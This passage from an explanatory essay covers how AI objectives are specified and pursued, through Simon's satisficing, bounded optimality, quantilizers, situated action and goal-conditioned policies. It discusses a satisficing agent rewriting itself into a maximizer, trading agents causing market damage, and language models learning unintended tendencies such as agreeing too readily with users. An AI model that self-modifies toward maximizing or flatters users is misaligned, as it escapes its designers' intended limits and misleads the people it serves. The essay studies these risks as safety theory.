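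The mathematics does not depend on whose preferences the machine serves. A designer could replace everyone's preferences with one dictator's, and the same calculation would lead the machine to defer to the dictator. Russell recommends building machines that serve people in general, but he does not claim that an intelligent machine must do so, and he worries that someone might deliberately deploy one that does not.

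Assistance games are also neutral about what the person wants. Russell lists the preferences of evil people among his unsolved problems, and the simplest game, with one person and one robot, does nothing to filter them out. If that person wanted every cup in the house smashed, a robot that played the game perfectly would learn this and smash them.

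## Rationality with limited computation

Russell's assistance games change how a machine learns its objective, but the machine still has to find the best action, which is often impossible. AIXI would need unlimited computing time, and even a chess player with a clear goal cannot examine every line of play. Some researchers have responded by changing what counts as a rational way to pursue an objective, and others by changing the objective so that an agent can stop searching once it finds an action that is good enough.

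### Simon's objection to the ideal maximizer

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to the "economic man" of traditional theory. Economic man must attach a payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently, and know what each action will lead to, or at least the probability of each outcome. Simon knew of no evidence that people do or can perform these calculations when a choice is at all complex.

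Simon proposed a simpler procedure, which he later named satisficing. The agent counts an outcome as satisfactory if it meets some aspiration level. It then examines its options one at a time and takes the first that is sure to be satisfactory. In chess, Simon estimated that eight moves by each player could unfold in about 10<sup>24</sup> legal ways. By looking only for a clearly winning position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two test positions.

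The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so repeated failure eventually makes some option acceptable. An agent can also respond to failure by looking for new options, and Simon thought more persistent agents would do this more. He once gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with odds they could not calculate. Many of them tried to invent safer choices that the problem did not allow.

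Simon's 1956 sequel dealt with the environment. In *Models of Environment*, Miłkowski (2016) counts this among the most important factors in Simon's theory. An animal that searches at random can eat well where food is plentiful and evenly spread, but might starve where food is scarce.

### A search with known costs

Suppose a woman is selling a house and receives one offer at a time. Offers are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, in some unit of money, and waiting for each one costs her 0.02. She accepts the first offer above a threshold *t*.

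If she has an offer of exactly *t*, the next offer will beat it with probability 1 − *t*, by (1 − *t*)/2 on average. Waiting for one more offer therefore gains her (1 − *t*)²/2, and at the best threshold this gain equals the cost:

(1 − *t*)²/2 = 0.02, so *t* = 0.8.

| Threshold | Average number of offers | Average accepted offer | Average waiting cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
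| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.4 | 0.575 |

A seller who takes the first offer above 0.8 is satisficing, but she is also maximizing her expected result after costs. The best threshold equals that expected result because she should accept an offer exactly when it beats what she can expect from continuing.

Simon derived the same rule in an appendix, for a seller with a deadline instead of a waiting cost. If she has three days and gets one offer a day, she must take the last day's offer, which is worth 0.5 on average. On the second day she should therefore accept anything above 0.5. If she follows that rule after rejecting the first offer, she will get 0.625 on average, so 0.625 is her threshold for the first day.

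Simon did not think this calculation made satisficing a branch of maximization. The calculation requires almost complete information about the offers the seller might receive on every later day, and he argued that people generally don't have this information and don't know what further searching will cost. He expected a real seller to start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust.

If such a seller starts with a threshold of 0.95 and lowers it by 0.05 after every refusal, her net result averages about 0.76, which is 95% of the best possible. She needs only a rough idea of the highest likely offer. But if waiting cost 0.08 per offer, her rule would average only about 0.44, compared with 0.6 for the best threshold, which would also be 0.6.

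### Is satisficing a different theory?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study how well simple rules fit particular environments, which they call ecological rationality. Hutchinson (2005), a member of the group, says its thesis is that rather simple rules work surprisingly well and are what people actually use.

One of these rules is called Take The Best. To guess which of two towns is larger, a person considers clues in order of reliability, such as whether a town has a university or a major football team. The person decides by the first clue that distinguishes the towns and ignores the rest. A formula that weighs every clue will usually fit the towns it was based on more closely than Take The Best does. But it can do worse on new towns if the sample was small, because some of its weights will reflect chance patterns in that sample.

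Gigerenzer argues that in most natural situations neither a brain nor a machine can compute the optimum. Accounting for the resources that search uses doesn't remove this difficulty and can make it worse, since the agent must then also calculate what each further step of search is worth.

Satisficing also leads to different predictions than maximizing. If one option is best, knowing a maximizer's goal and situation is enough to predict its choice. A satisficer's choice also depends on the order in which it examines the options, and Simon admitted that he had no theory of what determines that order.

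Satisficing also requires less of an agent's preferences than maximizing expected utility does. Suppose someone compares jobs by salary, climate and the pleasantness of the work. A maximizer needs to know how much extra salary would make up for a worse climate, while a satisficer needs only an acceptable minimum for each. The satisficer can therefore choose without the complete ranking that expected-utility theory requires.

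However, Simon did not see the two approaches as opposed. He accepted the question of whether one procedure is more rational than another, and said that answering it usually requires a broader standard that covers both. The seller's net result is one such standard. It is an objective, and neither Simon nor Gigerenzer's group restricts what the objective may be.

Many economists were unimpressed by this kind of work. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Edward Mason, Fritz Machlup and Milton Friedman had treated it as outside economics.

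### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, found Simon's work useful for describing people but thought it gave designers no general method. A designer could sometimes calculate the best aspiration level, but the rest of the agent's design stayed fixed. They proposed optimizing the agent's whole program.

Existing standards of rationality have problems when computation is limited. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long is rational only in principle. A program could instead choose which calculations are worth doing before each move, but making that choice also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

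Their alternative, bounded optimality, applies to programs rather than to individual actions or calculations. For a machine *M*, an environment *E* and a utility function *U*, the bounded-optimal program is

argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all programs *l* that *M* can run.

Here *V* is the expected value, according to *U*, of what happens when *M* runs *l* in *E*. At least one program always meets this standard, because the comparison includes only programs the machine can run. A program that does no planning at all can meet it.

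Russell and Subramanian illustrated the idea with a mail-sorting machine that must choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. One of their examples has three procedures for reading addresses. Procedure A takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. A procedure that has not finished by the deadline contributes nothing.

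| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at 8 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C only | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| A, then B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The slow procedure is best when it has 8 seconds and useless when it has 6. When the deadline is random, B does better than C because it finishes in time more often.

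The analysis does not depend on a particular utility function. Russell and Subramanian call the utility function "external to the agent" because it defines the designer's problem and the program need not represent it. If the post office wanted letters misrouted, the quality of each of the three procedures would change, but the designer would choose among them in the same way.

Finding the best program for a machine is usually infeasible. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know which of them played the best chess. They also defined a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine, once the problems are hard enough. They could construct such programs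 no matter how the utility of an action depends on time.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use a similar idea, resource rationality, to explain human thought. They assume that the mind makes the best use of limited time and computing power, work out what strategy it would then use, and compare that strategy with what people do. For example, people who estimate a quantity often start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. This could be sensible if further adjustment would take more time than the added accuracy is worth.

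A researcher who can freely assume both a person's goals and how much time and effort thinking takes them can make almost any behaviour look optimal, much as one can write a utility function for any policy. Explanations of this kind therefore need independent evidence about that time and effort, such as response times. They also take the person's goal as given.

### Aspiration levels as goals

In the house example, the threshold comes from the cost of waiting. An aspiration level can also be part of what an agent is trying to achieve. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes satisficing in this way and denies that it is merely a cheaper approximation to optimization. It studies a simple learning rule for an agent that repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown rewards. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

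(share of past trials) × (average reward − aspiration level).

Suppose an agent can choose between two levers, with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and has estimated both correctly. If its aspiration level is 0.5, only the better lever has a positive value, so the agent settles on it. If the level is 0.3, both levers are satisfactory, and the agent can get stuck on the worse one. For example, if the worse lever has had 80% of the pulls, its value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, while the better lever's is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

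With an aspiration level of 0.9, both values are negative. Pulling a lever makes its value more negative, so the agent keeps switching back to the other one. It ends up pulling the worse lever 37.5% of the time, indefinitely. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* also finds that exploration does not settle when the aspiration level is too high, and examines the effect of adjusting the level based on observations. Lowering the aspiration level over time, as Simon described, would eventually stop this search.

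Abel and Ho point to 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on another goal with a built-in limit, keeping the total of some quantity within a range. The agent's state includes a running total, so it can tell when it has enough. These recent results are about learning rules and formal goals and don't establish whether large AI systems would stop at "enough".

### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

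Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a machine that stops at "enough" can easily lose any safety advantage over one that seeks as much as possible. His satisficer accepts any action that brings its expected utility up to a target. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is 9, it meets that target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

If the satisficer can rewrite itself or build another machine, it could reach its target by creating a maximizer with the same utility function. The maximizer would get at least as much expected utility from the same situation, unless others penalized it for being a maximizer. Creating one could also be easier than working out a complicated plan.

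A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target expected total only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9 and get 10, raising her expected total to (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

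Other commenters pointed out ways around this. An agent that chose a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9 paperclips. If Sally's utility function counted no paperclips beyond the ninth, she would gain nothing from holding out for 10. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. Like the creature that keeps its temperature within a range, it would still have a reason to go on making its success slightly more certain.

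These two designs also respond differently to long odds. A 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips gives an expected total of 10. That meets Armstrong's target of 9, but it is almost worthless to an agent that places no value on paperclips beyond the ninth.

A satisficer that can already reach its aspiration level does not need to build a maximizer, so Armstrong's argument does not show that every satisficer will build one. But such an agent often has no reason to avoid building one. If several plans are good enough, the aspiration level does not determine which one it chooses, and a simple plan such as "write a maximizer" might be among the first it finds.

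### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *q*-quantilizer, a design that specifies how to choose among good options. MIRI, the research institute where she worked, explained it in the announcement *New paper* (2015). The designer supplies a trusted distribution over actions, such as one based on how likely a person would be to take each of them. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. With *q* = 1 it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches 0 it approaches a maximizer.

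If the trusted distribution gives an action the probability *D*(*a*), the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. For any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, its expected cost is therefore at most

Σ [*D*(*a*)/*q*] × *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × (expected cost under the trusted distribution).

Suppose a program chooses among 1,000 trading plans, with expected profits of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. A human trader would be equally likely to adopt any of them. The designer does not realize that the most profitable plan would crash the market and cause 1,000 units of damage to other people.

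| *q* | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the trader) | 500.5 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 950.5 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 995.5 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.001 (maximizes profit) | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

Going from imitation to *q* = 0.1 achieves 90% of the possible gain in profit and multiplies the expected damage by ten. Each further tenfold reduction in *q* adds little profit and multiplies the expected damage by ten again.

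Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy with this cost guarantee. If the designer knows only that actions drawn from the trusted distribution have a low average cost, any action could be the source of that cost. The agent therefore cannot safely make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, and it does best by raising the actions with the highest utility to that limit.

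The same limit applies to building a maximizer. If people would do this one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer would do it at most one time in 100,000. But if the distribution is based on people who often build maximizers, the quantilizer may build them too.

MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes ten separate choices could make a particular sequence of actions up to 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely as under the trusted distribution. A designer could restore the original guarantee by having the agent draw a whole policy once, but this would require a trusted distribution over whole policies.

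*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied quantilizing to agents whose reward signal may be wrong. The designer sets the agent's threshold, and the paper leaves open how the agent might adjust it as it learns.

A simple method gives a similar guarantee for a single answer. If a language model generates ten answers and a program keeps the highest-scoring one, no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the model alone. Training a system to behave like a quantilizer is harder, and a researcher who favours risk-averse AI calls it an open problem in a comment thread on Forethought's newsletter. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

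### If computation were free

We can test whether a limit comes from an agent's means or its ends by asking what the agent would do if search and computation were unrestricted. The house seller's threshold would rise from 0.8 to 0.98 if the cost of waiting fell from 0.02 to 0.0002, and with no cost she would hold out for the highest possible offer. A mail sorter with unlimited speed would use its most accurate procedure for every letter. Bounded optimality and resource rationality likewise change how an agent pursues its objective without changing the objective itself.

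Someone who wanted only an adequate salary and a tolerable climate would still take the first job that offered both, even if she could easily look for another, because her aspiration levels are part of her goal. A 0.1-quantilizer with unlimited computing power would still draw from the top tenth of its distribution of actions. Its utility function can be the same as a maximizer's, but its designer has made it use that function differently.

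A quantilizer's trusted distribution also limits the harm a bad utility function can do. If someone ranked the 1,000 trading plans by damage instead of profit, a maximizer would crash the market every time, while a 0.1-quantilizer would crash it one time in a hundred. The quantilizer's expected damage would still be 10.

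## Acting without an explicit objective

The best program for a given machine need not contain its own objective, as Russell and Subramanian noted when they called the utility function external to the agent. In the 1980s, several researchers argued more broadly that much intelligent behaviour, in people as well as machines, comes from responding to the situation at hand. AI had previously assumed that an agent stores a goal, derives a plan from it and carries out the plan. The researchers' view became known as "situated action".

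### Plans as maps

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied how people used a photocopier at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Her report *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which became an influential book in 1987, begins by comparing two navigators. The European plots a course in advance and tries to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off for his destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the side of the boat. He can point to his objective at any moment but cannot describe his course.

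The Trukese navigator has an objective but no plan. Suchman mainly criticised plans, which she compared to maps. A plan can be vague because the person using it can see what the circumstances require, just as a map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can look at it. She concluded that plans neither determine what people do nor adequately describe it afterwards.

The copier had an "expert help system" that worked the way she thought people did not. It asked users about the job, took their answers as a statement of what they intended, and chose a plan. It then displayed instructions, each set ending with an action that the copier could detect, such as closing a cover. To choose the next display, it worked backwards from the finished job:

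- Printing requires someone to press Start.
- Before that, the control panel must be set, the document handler raised, the document cover closed and the machine ready.
- If one of these conditions does not hold, the system returns to the step that would satisfy it and displays the instructions for that step.

Suchman filmed people using the system for the first time. Many worked in pairs, so they explained to each other what they thought was happening. She divided her transcripts into four columns: what the users did that the machine could not detect, what they did that it could detect, what it showed them, and the designer's reason for showing it. The first column contained most of the information needed to understand the users' actions.

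In one session, two people had started to copy a bound document when they found that it was larger than standard paper. They started again and selected reduction. The cover was still closed, so the system skipped the earlier instructions and displayed the instruction to press Start. It seemed to have tracked their actions, although it could not detect whether there was a document on the glass. In another case, the copies came out with pages in the wrong order, and the users tried again. The copier could not detect page order, so nothing in its state showed that the first attempt had failed.

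Better sensors would have solved some of these problems without any change to the theory of action behind the system. Observations of a few people struggling with one copier cannot establish how people act in general, but the study shows how a plan that looks complete to its designer can depend on users to notice what the plan leaves out. Suchman never denied that plans are useful. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* quotes her later remark that people refer to a plan along the way, but it "doesn't literally get you from here to there".

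### A program that plays Pengo

Suchman studied people, while Philip Agre and David Chapman built a program. In *Pengi* (1987), they accepted that people often make plans but held that people continually decide what to do now, and that this precedes and underlies any planning. Their program, also called Pengi, plays the video game Pengo, in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. The penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block into it.

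Pengi represents things by their relation to the penguin and to what the penguin is doing, such as "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" or "the-block-I'm-pushing". A conventional program might instead give each bee a name and track its position. One of Pengi's rules is to run away when chased. If the bee stops chasing the penguin, that rule no longer applies and another does. If a second bee starts chasing it, the same rule covers both bees, and Pengi does not need to distinguish between them.

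Agre and Chapman called the result "apparently planful activity" without explicit models of the world. However, Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, a critique of the whole movement, point out that Pengi needs rules for every situation the game can produce, and that everything that matters in Pengo is visible on the screen.

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman argued that plans are neither necessary nor necessarily useful for acting. He adapted Pengi's method to a program that stacks lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" without ever needing a complete description of the blocks. To check whether a block is free to move, the program puts one marker on it and moves a second marker up the stack to the highest block. If both markers are on the same block, nothing is on top of it. Otherwise, the program removes the top block and checks again.

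### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks applied a similar idea to machines that moved around real offices. His "subsumption architecture" consists of layers of simple modules that send each other messages. Each layer can on its own connect sensing to action, and the designer gets one layer working before adding the next.

- *Avoid.* Sonar sensors report the distance and direction of nearby objects. One module stops the robot if something is straight ahead. Another treats every object as if it were pushing the robot away and adds up the pushes. If the total is large enough, the robot turns away.
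- *Wander.* The second layer makes the robot move around.
- *Explore.* The third layer sends it to look at distant places.

Suppose a wall ahead pushes the robot backwards with a strength of 4, and a chair on its left pushes it to the right with a strength of 3. The total push has a strength of 5 (the square root of 4² + 3²) and points backwards and to the right. If the threshold is below 5, the robot turns that way.

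A higher layer can override or block messages in a lower one, but the lower layers keep working if the higher ones fail. A robot heading for a far corner will therefore still swerve around a chair. No module holds a map of the office or a statement of the robot's purpose. The historical survey *Intelligence without Representation* quotes Brooks as rejecting explicit representations of goals within the machine, while allowing partial models of the world.

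The robots could wander and explore an ordinary office, which was impressive for such simple machines. Brooks then aimed for insect-level intelligence by 1990, but Vera and Simon found no report that he had achieved it. Herbert, another robot from his laboratory, was supposed to fetch drinks cans, but there is no record of it completing the whole task without a fault. Each new layer also interfered with those below it, so adding layers became harder. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks reported that later work of this kind did use plans and goals, though not in the traditional way.

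### Do these systems use symbols and goals?

Vera and Simon replied that Pengi and Brooks's robots are ordinary symbol systems. They define a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that can stand for something. It does not have to be a word, and its user does not have to be conscious of it. "The-bee-that-is-chasing-me" stands for whichever bee is doing the chasing, much as "she" stands for different people in different conversations. The markers in Chapman's program must also be inside the program, since they are not on the blocks themselves.

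This is convincing, but the definition is so broad that a thermostat's temperature reading would seem to satisfy it too. Vera and Simon also make a stronger claim, that purposive action requires an agent to represent at least its goals and some relation between goal, situation and action. Yet one of their own examples of a minimal representation is the rule "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left", which does not test for a stored goal, although other rules can. Evidence that Pengi contains symbols for bees does not establish that it also contains a symbol for winning.

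Their account of the Tower of Hanoi separates goals from plans more clearly. In this puzzle, disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to another peg, one at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. One program stores a list of unfinished subgoals and never looks at the pegs, so it fails if someone moves a disk. Another looks before every move:

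1. It finds the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg.
2. If that disk can move there, the program moves it.
3. If not, the program finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one to the remaining peg.
4. It repeats the third step until some disk can move, and then starts again from the first.

Suppose three disks are on peg A and the target is peg C. The large disk cannot move because the middle one is on top of it, so the middle disk should go to B. The small disk blocks that move, so the program moves it to C. It then checks the disks again and finds that the middle disk can go to B. If someone rearranges the disks, the program continues from the new arrangement. It has no plan for the whole puzzle, but it stores its current goal, and its rules refer to a target peg.

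Beginners at the puzzle often use a version of this method. As they become more skilled, they tend to plan how to move whole stacks. This counts against the idea that expertise always replaces plans with immediate responses.

Suchman had written that people who plan a canoe route through rapids abandon the plan once they are in the water and rely on their skills. Vera and Simon answered that an expert dodges a rock and then heads back towards the planned route, and that a good plan reduces the number of emergencies. Both sides agree that the canoeist has to watch the river, but they disagree about whether a stored strategy guides the canoeist's actions.

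Some tasks do require a stored goal. Navlab, a robot vehicle that Vera and Simon describe, could follow a road with a neural network trained on a human driver's behaviour. But its builders reported that the networks "cannot decide to turn left to reach a goal". A separate program with a map took over at junctions. Using both, Navlab drove a half-mile suburban course with three intersections.

A vehicle with a single destination, like Russell and Norvig's reflex taxi, can manage with fixed rules. If it sometimes went to the airport and sometimes to a school, a junction would look the same on both trips but require different turns. The taxi would need a record of where it was going, unless it could tell from its surroundings. A stored goal is therefore most useful when an agent's objective can change and the agent cannot perceive which one applies.

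In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) likewise accepts that reasoning is unnecessary for a "startling amount" of intelligent activity. A creature can cope with fairly sophisticated surroundings if its senses respond to the right features. But he argues that there is a limit to what it can do without concepts. Vera and Simon give the example of a chimpanzee that someone carries to hidden food by a roundabout path. If it knows the area, it later takes the most direct route back, which no feature of the original path would lead it to do.

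Other researchers accepted the need for quick responses but kept explicit goals in the design process. In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, Kaelbling (1987) argued that a robot that follows a plan without checking the plan's effects is acceptable only for simple tasks in carefully engineered settings. She and Stanley Rosenschein developed ways to compile goals into reactive machines. The designer writes a goal and rules for reducing it to simpler ones, and a compiler turns these into a circuit that connects inputs to actions. The circuit can respond quickly without looking up the goal.

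In the same way, a route planner could compile the goal of reaching the airport quickly into two rules: from home, drive to the junction; at the junction, take the motorway. A car following these rules would be another reflex taxi, with no representation of the airport, but its designer could redirect it by changing the goal and recompiling the rules.

### Whose goal is it?

Much of this dispute comes from using "goal" for three things: a goal represented inside a system, a goal its designer had in building it, and a goal an observer attributes to it. Suchman takes an example from the philosopher John Searle that helps to separate them. A man shops from a list his wife has written, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. The two lists end up identical, but if the man has bought pork chops instead of bacon, the detective can correct his own list by crossing out "bacon",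 whereas the shopper cannot correct his mistake that way.

The wife is like a designer, the shopper's list is like a goal represented inside a system, and the detective's list records what an observer can infer. The shopper could instead have no list but have learned a route through the shop that always leads him to the same four items. His wife would still have an aim and the detective could still infer one, but the shopper would no longer need to represent a goal.

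| System | Goal represented inside it | Designer's goal | Goal an observer might attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier help system | Completing the job the user selected | Help people use the copier | Respond to what the users are doing |
| Pengi | None stated | Play Pengo | Escape from a bee |
| Brooks's robot | None stated | Explore an office without collisions | See what is in the far corner |
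| Tower of Hanoi program that looks before each move | The next move and the target peg | Solve the puzzle without a list of subgoals | Solve the puzzle |
| Compiled circuit | None required | Whatever goal the designer gave the compiler | Often the same goal |

An observer can attribute a goal to behaviour that has none. Suchman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. They believed a counsellor in another room was answering, but the answers were random. One student asked whether to study at school every evening, got a "no", and took it as advice not to. When answers conflicted, students decided that the counsellor had learned more or had a deeper reason. Behaviour that seems to have a goal is therefore weak evidence that the goal exists, unless the observer can use the supposed goal to predict something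 new.

Pengi and Brooks's robots show that some purposeful-looking behaviour does not require an explicit internal goal. Their designers did have objectives, however, and chose rules that served them, so these systems are not evidence that such behaviour can arise without any objective.

### Agents built from language models

Many developers now build agents around a language model, giving it tools, memory and a way to plan. Such an agent receives an instruction in words, writes down steps, uses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. The success of these agents supports Vera and Simon's view that explicit symbols, goals and plans can guide flexible action, and is evidence against any claim that plans only hinder it.

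However, the way these agents use plans resembles Suchman's account. The copier's program determined which instruction came next. In a typical language agent, the written plan is part of the text the model reads before choosing a step, along with error messages and anything else the agent has found. The agent can drop the plan if, for example, a file is missing. Vera and Simon could reasonably call this a strategy, since they never claimed that plans were fixed sequences of actions. These agents give less support to Brooks's approach of leaving out explicit goals.

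The three kinds of goal can also differ in a language agent. The user's instruction is explicit in the text, while the developers had their own aims when they trained the model. Training may also leave tendencies that nobody intended or put in an instruction, such as agreeing too readily with users. An observer has to infer these tendencies from the agent's behavior, so a goal found in the text does not account for everything that guides the agent.

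Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, argue that calling AI systems agents is often misleading. They distinguish "agentic" systems, which appear to act autonomously and pursue goals, from "agential" ones, which produce and maintain themselves. They class language agents as agentic and, at present, only living things as agential. They describe today's agentic AI as a sophisticated facade over mathematical operations, and recommend more research on world models, the dynamics of whole systems, and the computing abilities of physical materials.

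The word "agent" covers too much, since some definitions admit thermostats or even soap bubbles. Words such as "belief" and "goal" also add nothing to a calculation of what a neural network will output, but a lower-level description does not make a higher-level one false. It is useful to model a chess program as trying to win, even though the program is also nothing but arithmetic.

Gardner and Baulin also report the criticism that language agents have no goal-directedness independent of their prompts. This criticism concerns where an agent's goal comes from, not whether the agent pursues it. An employee can pursue a goal that came entirely from her manager. They also surveyed the literature and found a persistent gap between theoretical criticism and practical work, but this is evidence about what researchers write and doesn't establish that the agent framework has held AI back.

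### Are ends arbitrary or just not stored separately?

Suchman, Agre and Chapman, and Brooks challenged the idea that intelligent action must come from a separate goal or plan. Their arguments are consistent with ends being arbitrary, in the sense that a designer could have chosen others. If a builder reversed the pushes in the lowest layer of Brooks's robot, the same kind of architecture would steer it towards furniture instead of away from it.

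Their designs do make objectives harder to change. Pengi has a category for bees that are chasing it because its job is to survive them. If its job were to arrange the ice blocks in a square, that category would be little use, and the designer would have to add new categories as well as new rules. Chapman did this kind of work when he adapted the method to lettered blocks. Much of such an agent's competence is specific to its objective, so a designer who replaces the objective loses some of the competence. This limits how easily one can change a particular machine, but it does not show that nobody could build an equally competent machine with the other objective.

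Enactive accounts of life and mind go further and hold that living things have ends of their own because an organism continually produces and maintains itself. On this view, food matters to a bacterium because the bacterium would die without it, whether or not anyone attributes a goal to the bacterium. Ashby's homeostat also kept certain quantities within limits, but Ashby chose the limits, and the machine stayed intact when a magnet moved past them. Gardner and Baulin similarly call the agency of organisms intrinsic and ground it in self-production.

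If this is right, at least one goal of a living thing, staying alive, is not an arbitrary addition to it. An evolutionary objection to the orthogonality thesis starts from a related idea. But the goal of staying alive does not determine most other goals, since people who all need food and warmth pursue very different careers, religions and hobbies. Survival also does not always come first, because people sometimes die for a cause.

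The account also applies less to machines that do not produce or maintain themselves. Gardner and Baulin classify language agents as having no intrinsic ends, so on their view nothing in such an agent's nature favours one instruction over another. A machine that did maintain itself might be different, but one would still have to show that its interest in continuing to exist ruled out an arbitrary goal such as collecting teaspoons.

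## Objectives supplied as inputs

Changing Pengi's objective would mean rewriting much of the program, but a person who uses a language model can change its objective by typing a new sentence. Systems like this have a goal-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes a description of the goal as an input and acts accordingly. The route planner also took its goal as an input, but programmers wrote the procedure that used it. A goal-conditioned policy learns what to do with a goal during training, and it can learn other things at the same time.

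### One network for many goals

In a Markov decision process, a value function is defined for one reward function, so an agent with a hundred goals would need a hundred value functions. In *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), Schaul, Horgan and colleagues made the goal a second input to the value function, so that *V*(*s*, *g*) is the return an agent can expect from state *s* if its goal is *g*. They trained a neural network to estimate *V*(*s*, *g*) so that what it learned about some goals could carry over to similar goals it had not been trained on.

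Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five rooms. It receives a reward of 1 for entering its goal room, which ends the attempt, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of room 3 is 1 if the goal is room 4 and 0.9 if the goal is room 5. The robot doesn't know these values at first and can learn them only if it sometimes reaches the goal. In a large building, it might wander for a very long time before it reached the right room.

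*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gets around this by relabelling failures. Suppose the robot starts in room 3 with room 5 as its goal. It moves right to room 4, left to room 3, and left again to room 2, where its time runs out. It has earned nothing, so the attempt gives it no reason to prefer one move to another. The learning algorithm now treats the same moves as an attempt to reach room 2, and works backwards:

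- Moving left from room 3 enters the goal room, so it is worth 1.
- Moving left from room 4 leads to room 3, where the best known move is worth 1, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- Moving right from room 3 leads to room 4, where the best known move is worth 0.9, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The robot has learned to go left from room 3 when its goal is room 2. The algorithm can also relabel the first move of the same failed attempt as a success at reaching room 4, which makes moving right from room 3 worth 1 for that goal.

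Relabelling is legitimate because the goal affects only the rewards. Moving left would have taken the robot from room 3 to room 2 whatever its goal. The method also needs a way to check whether a given state meets a given goal. Relabelling teaches the robot nothing directly about room 5, which it never reached. For the robot to get there, the network has to generalize from other cases in which moving right helped the robot reach a room on the right.

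A return-conditioned sequence model receives its goal as a number. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on records of past behaviour to predict each action from the preceding states and actions and from the total reward the agent went on to collect. An operator then enters the total they want, and the network produces the actions that usually went with such a total.

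This can go wrong when luck affects the results. Suppose the records contain a safe action that always yields a reward of 5 and a gamble that yields 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every record with a total of 10 contains the gamble, so a network that has learned the records perfectly will gamble when asked for 10 and get 1 on average, although it would get 5 if asked for 5.

An agent that is competent at two goals separately also isn't necessarily competent at both together. Abel and Ho imagine a rat with two paths to a big piece of cheese. The path on one side passes a small blue cheese, and the path on the other side passes a small pink one. Averaging the two paths would take the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. To get all three, the rat has to combine the goals before it works out a path.

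### Following instructions

A language model starts with the fixed task of predicting how a text continues. Smart and colleagues point out that a model can do this well without being useful or safe. Given the sentence "Write a letter to my landlord about the heating", it might continue with similar requests, because such a sentence can appear in a list of requests.

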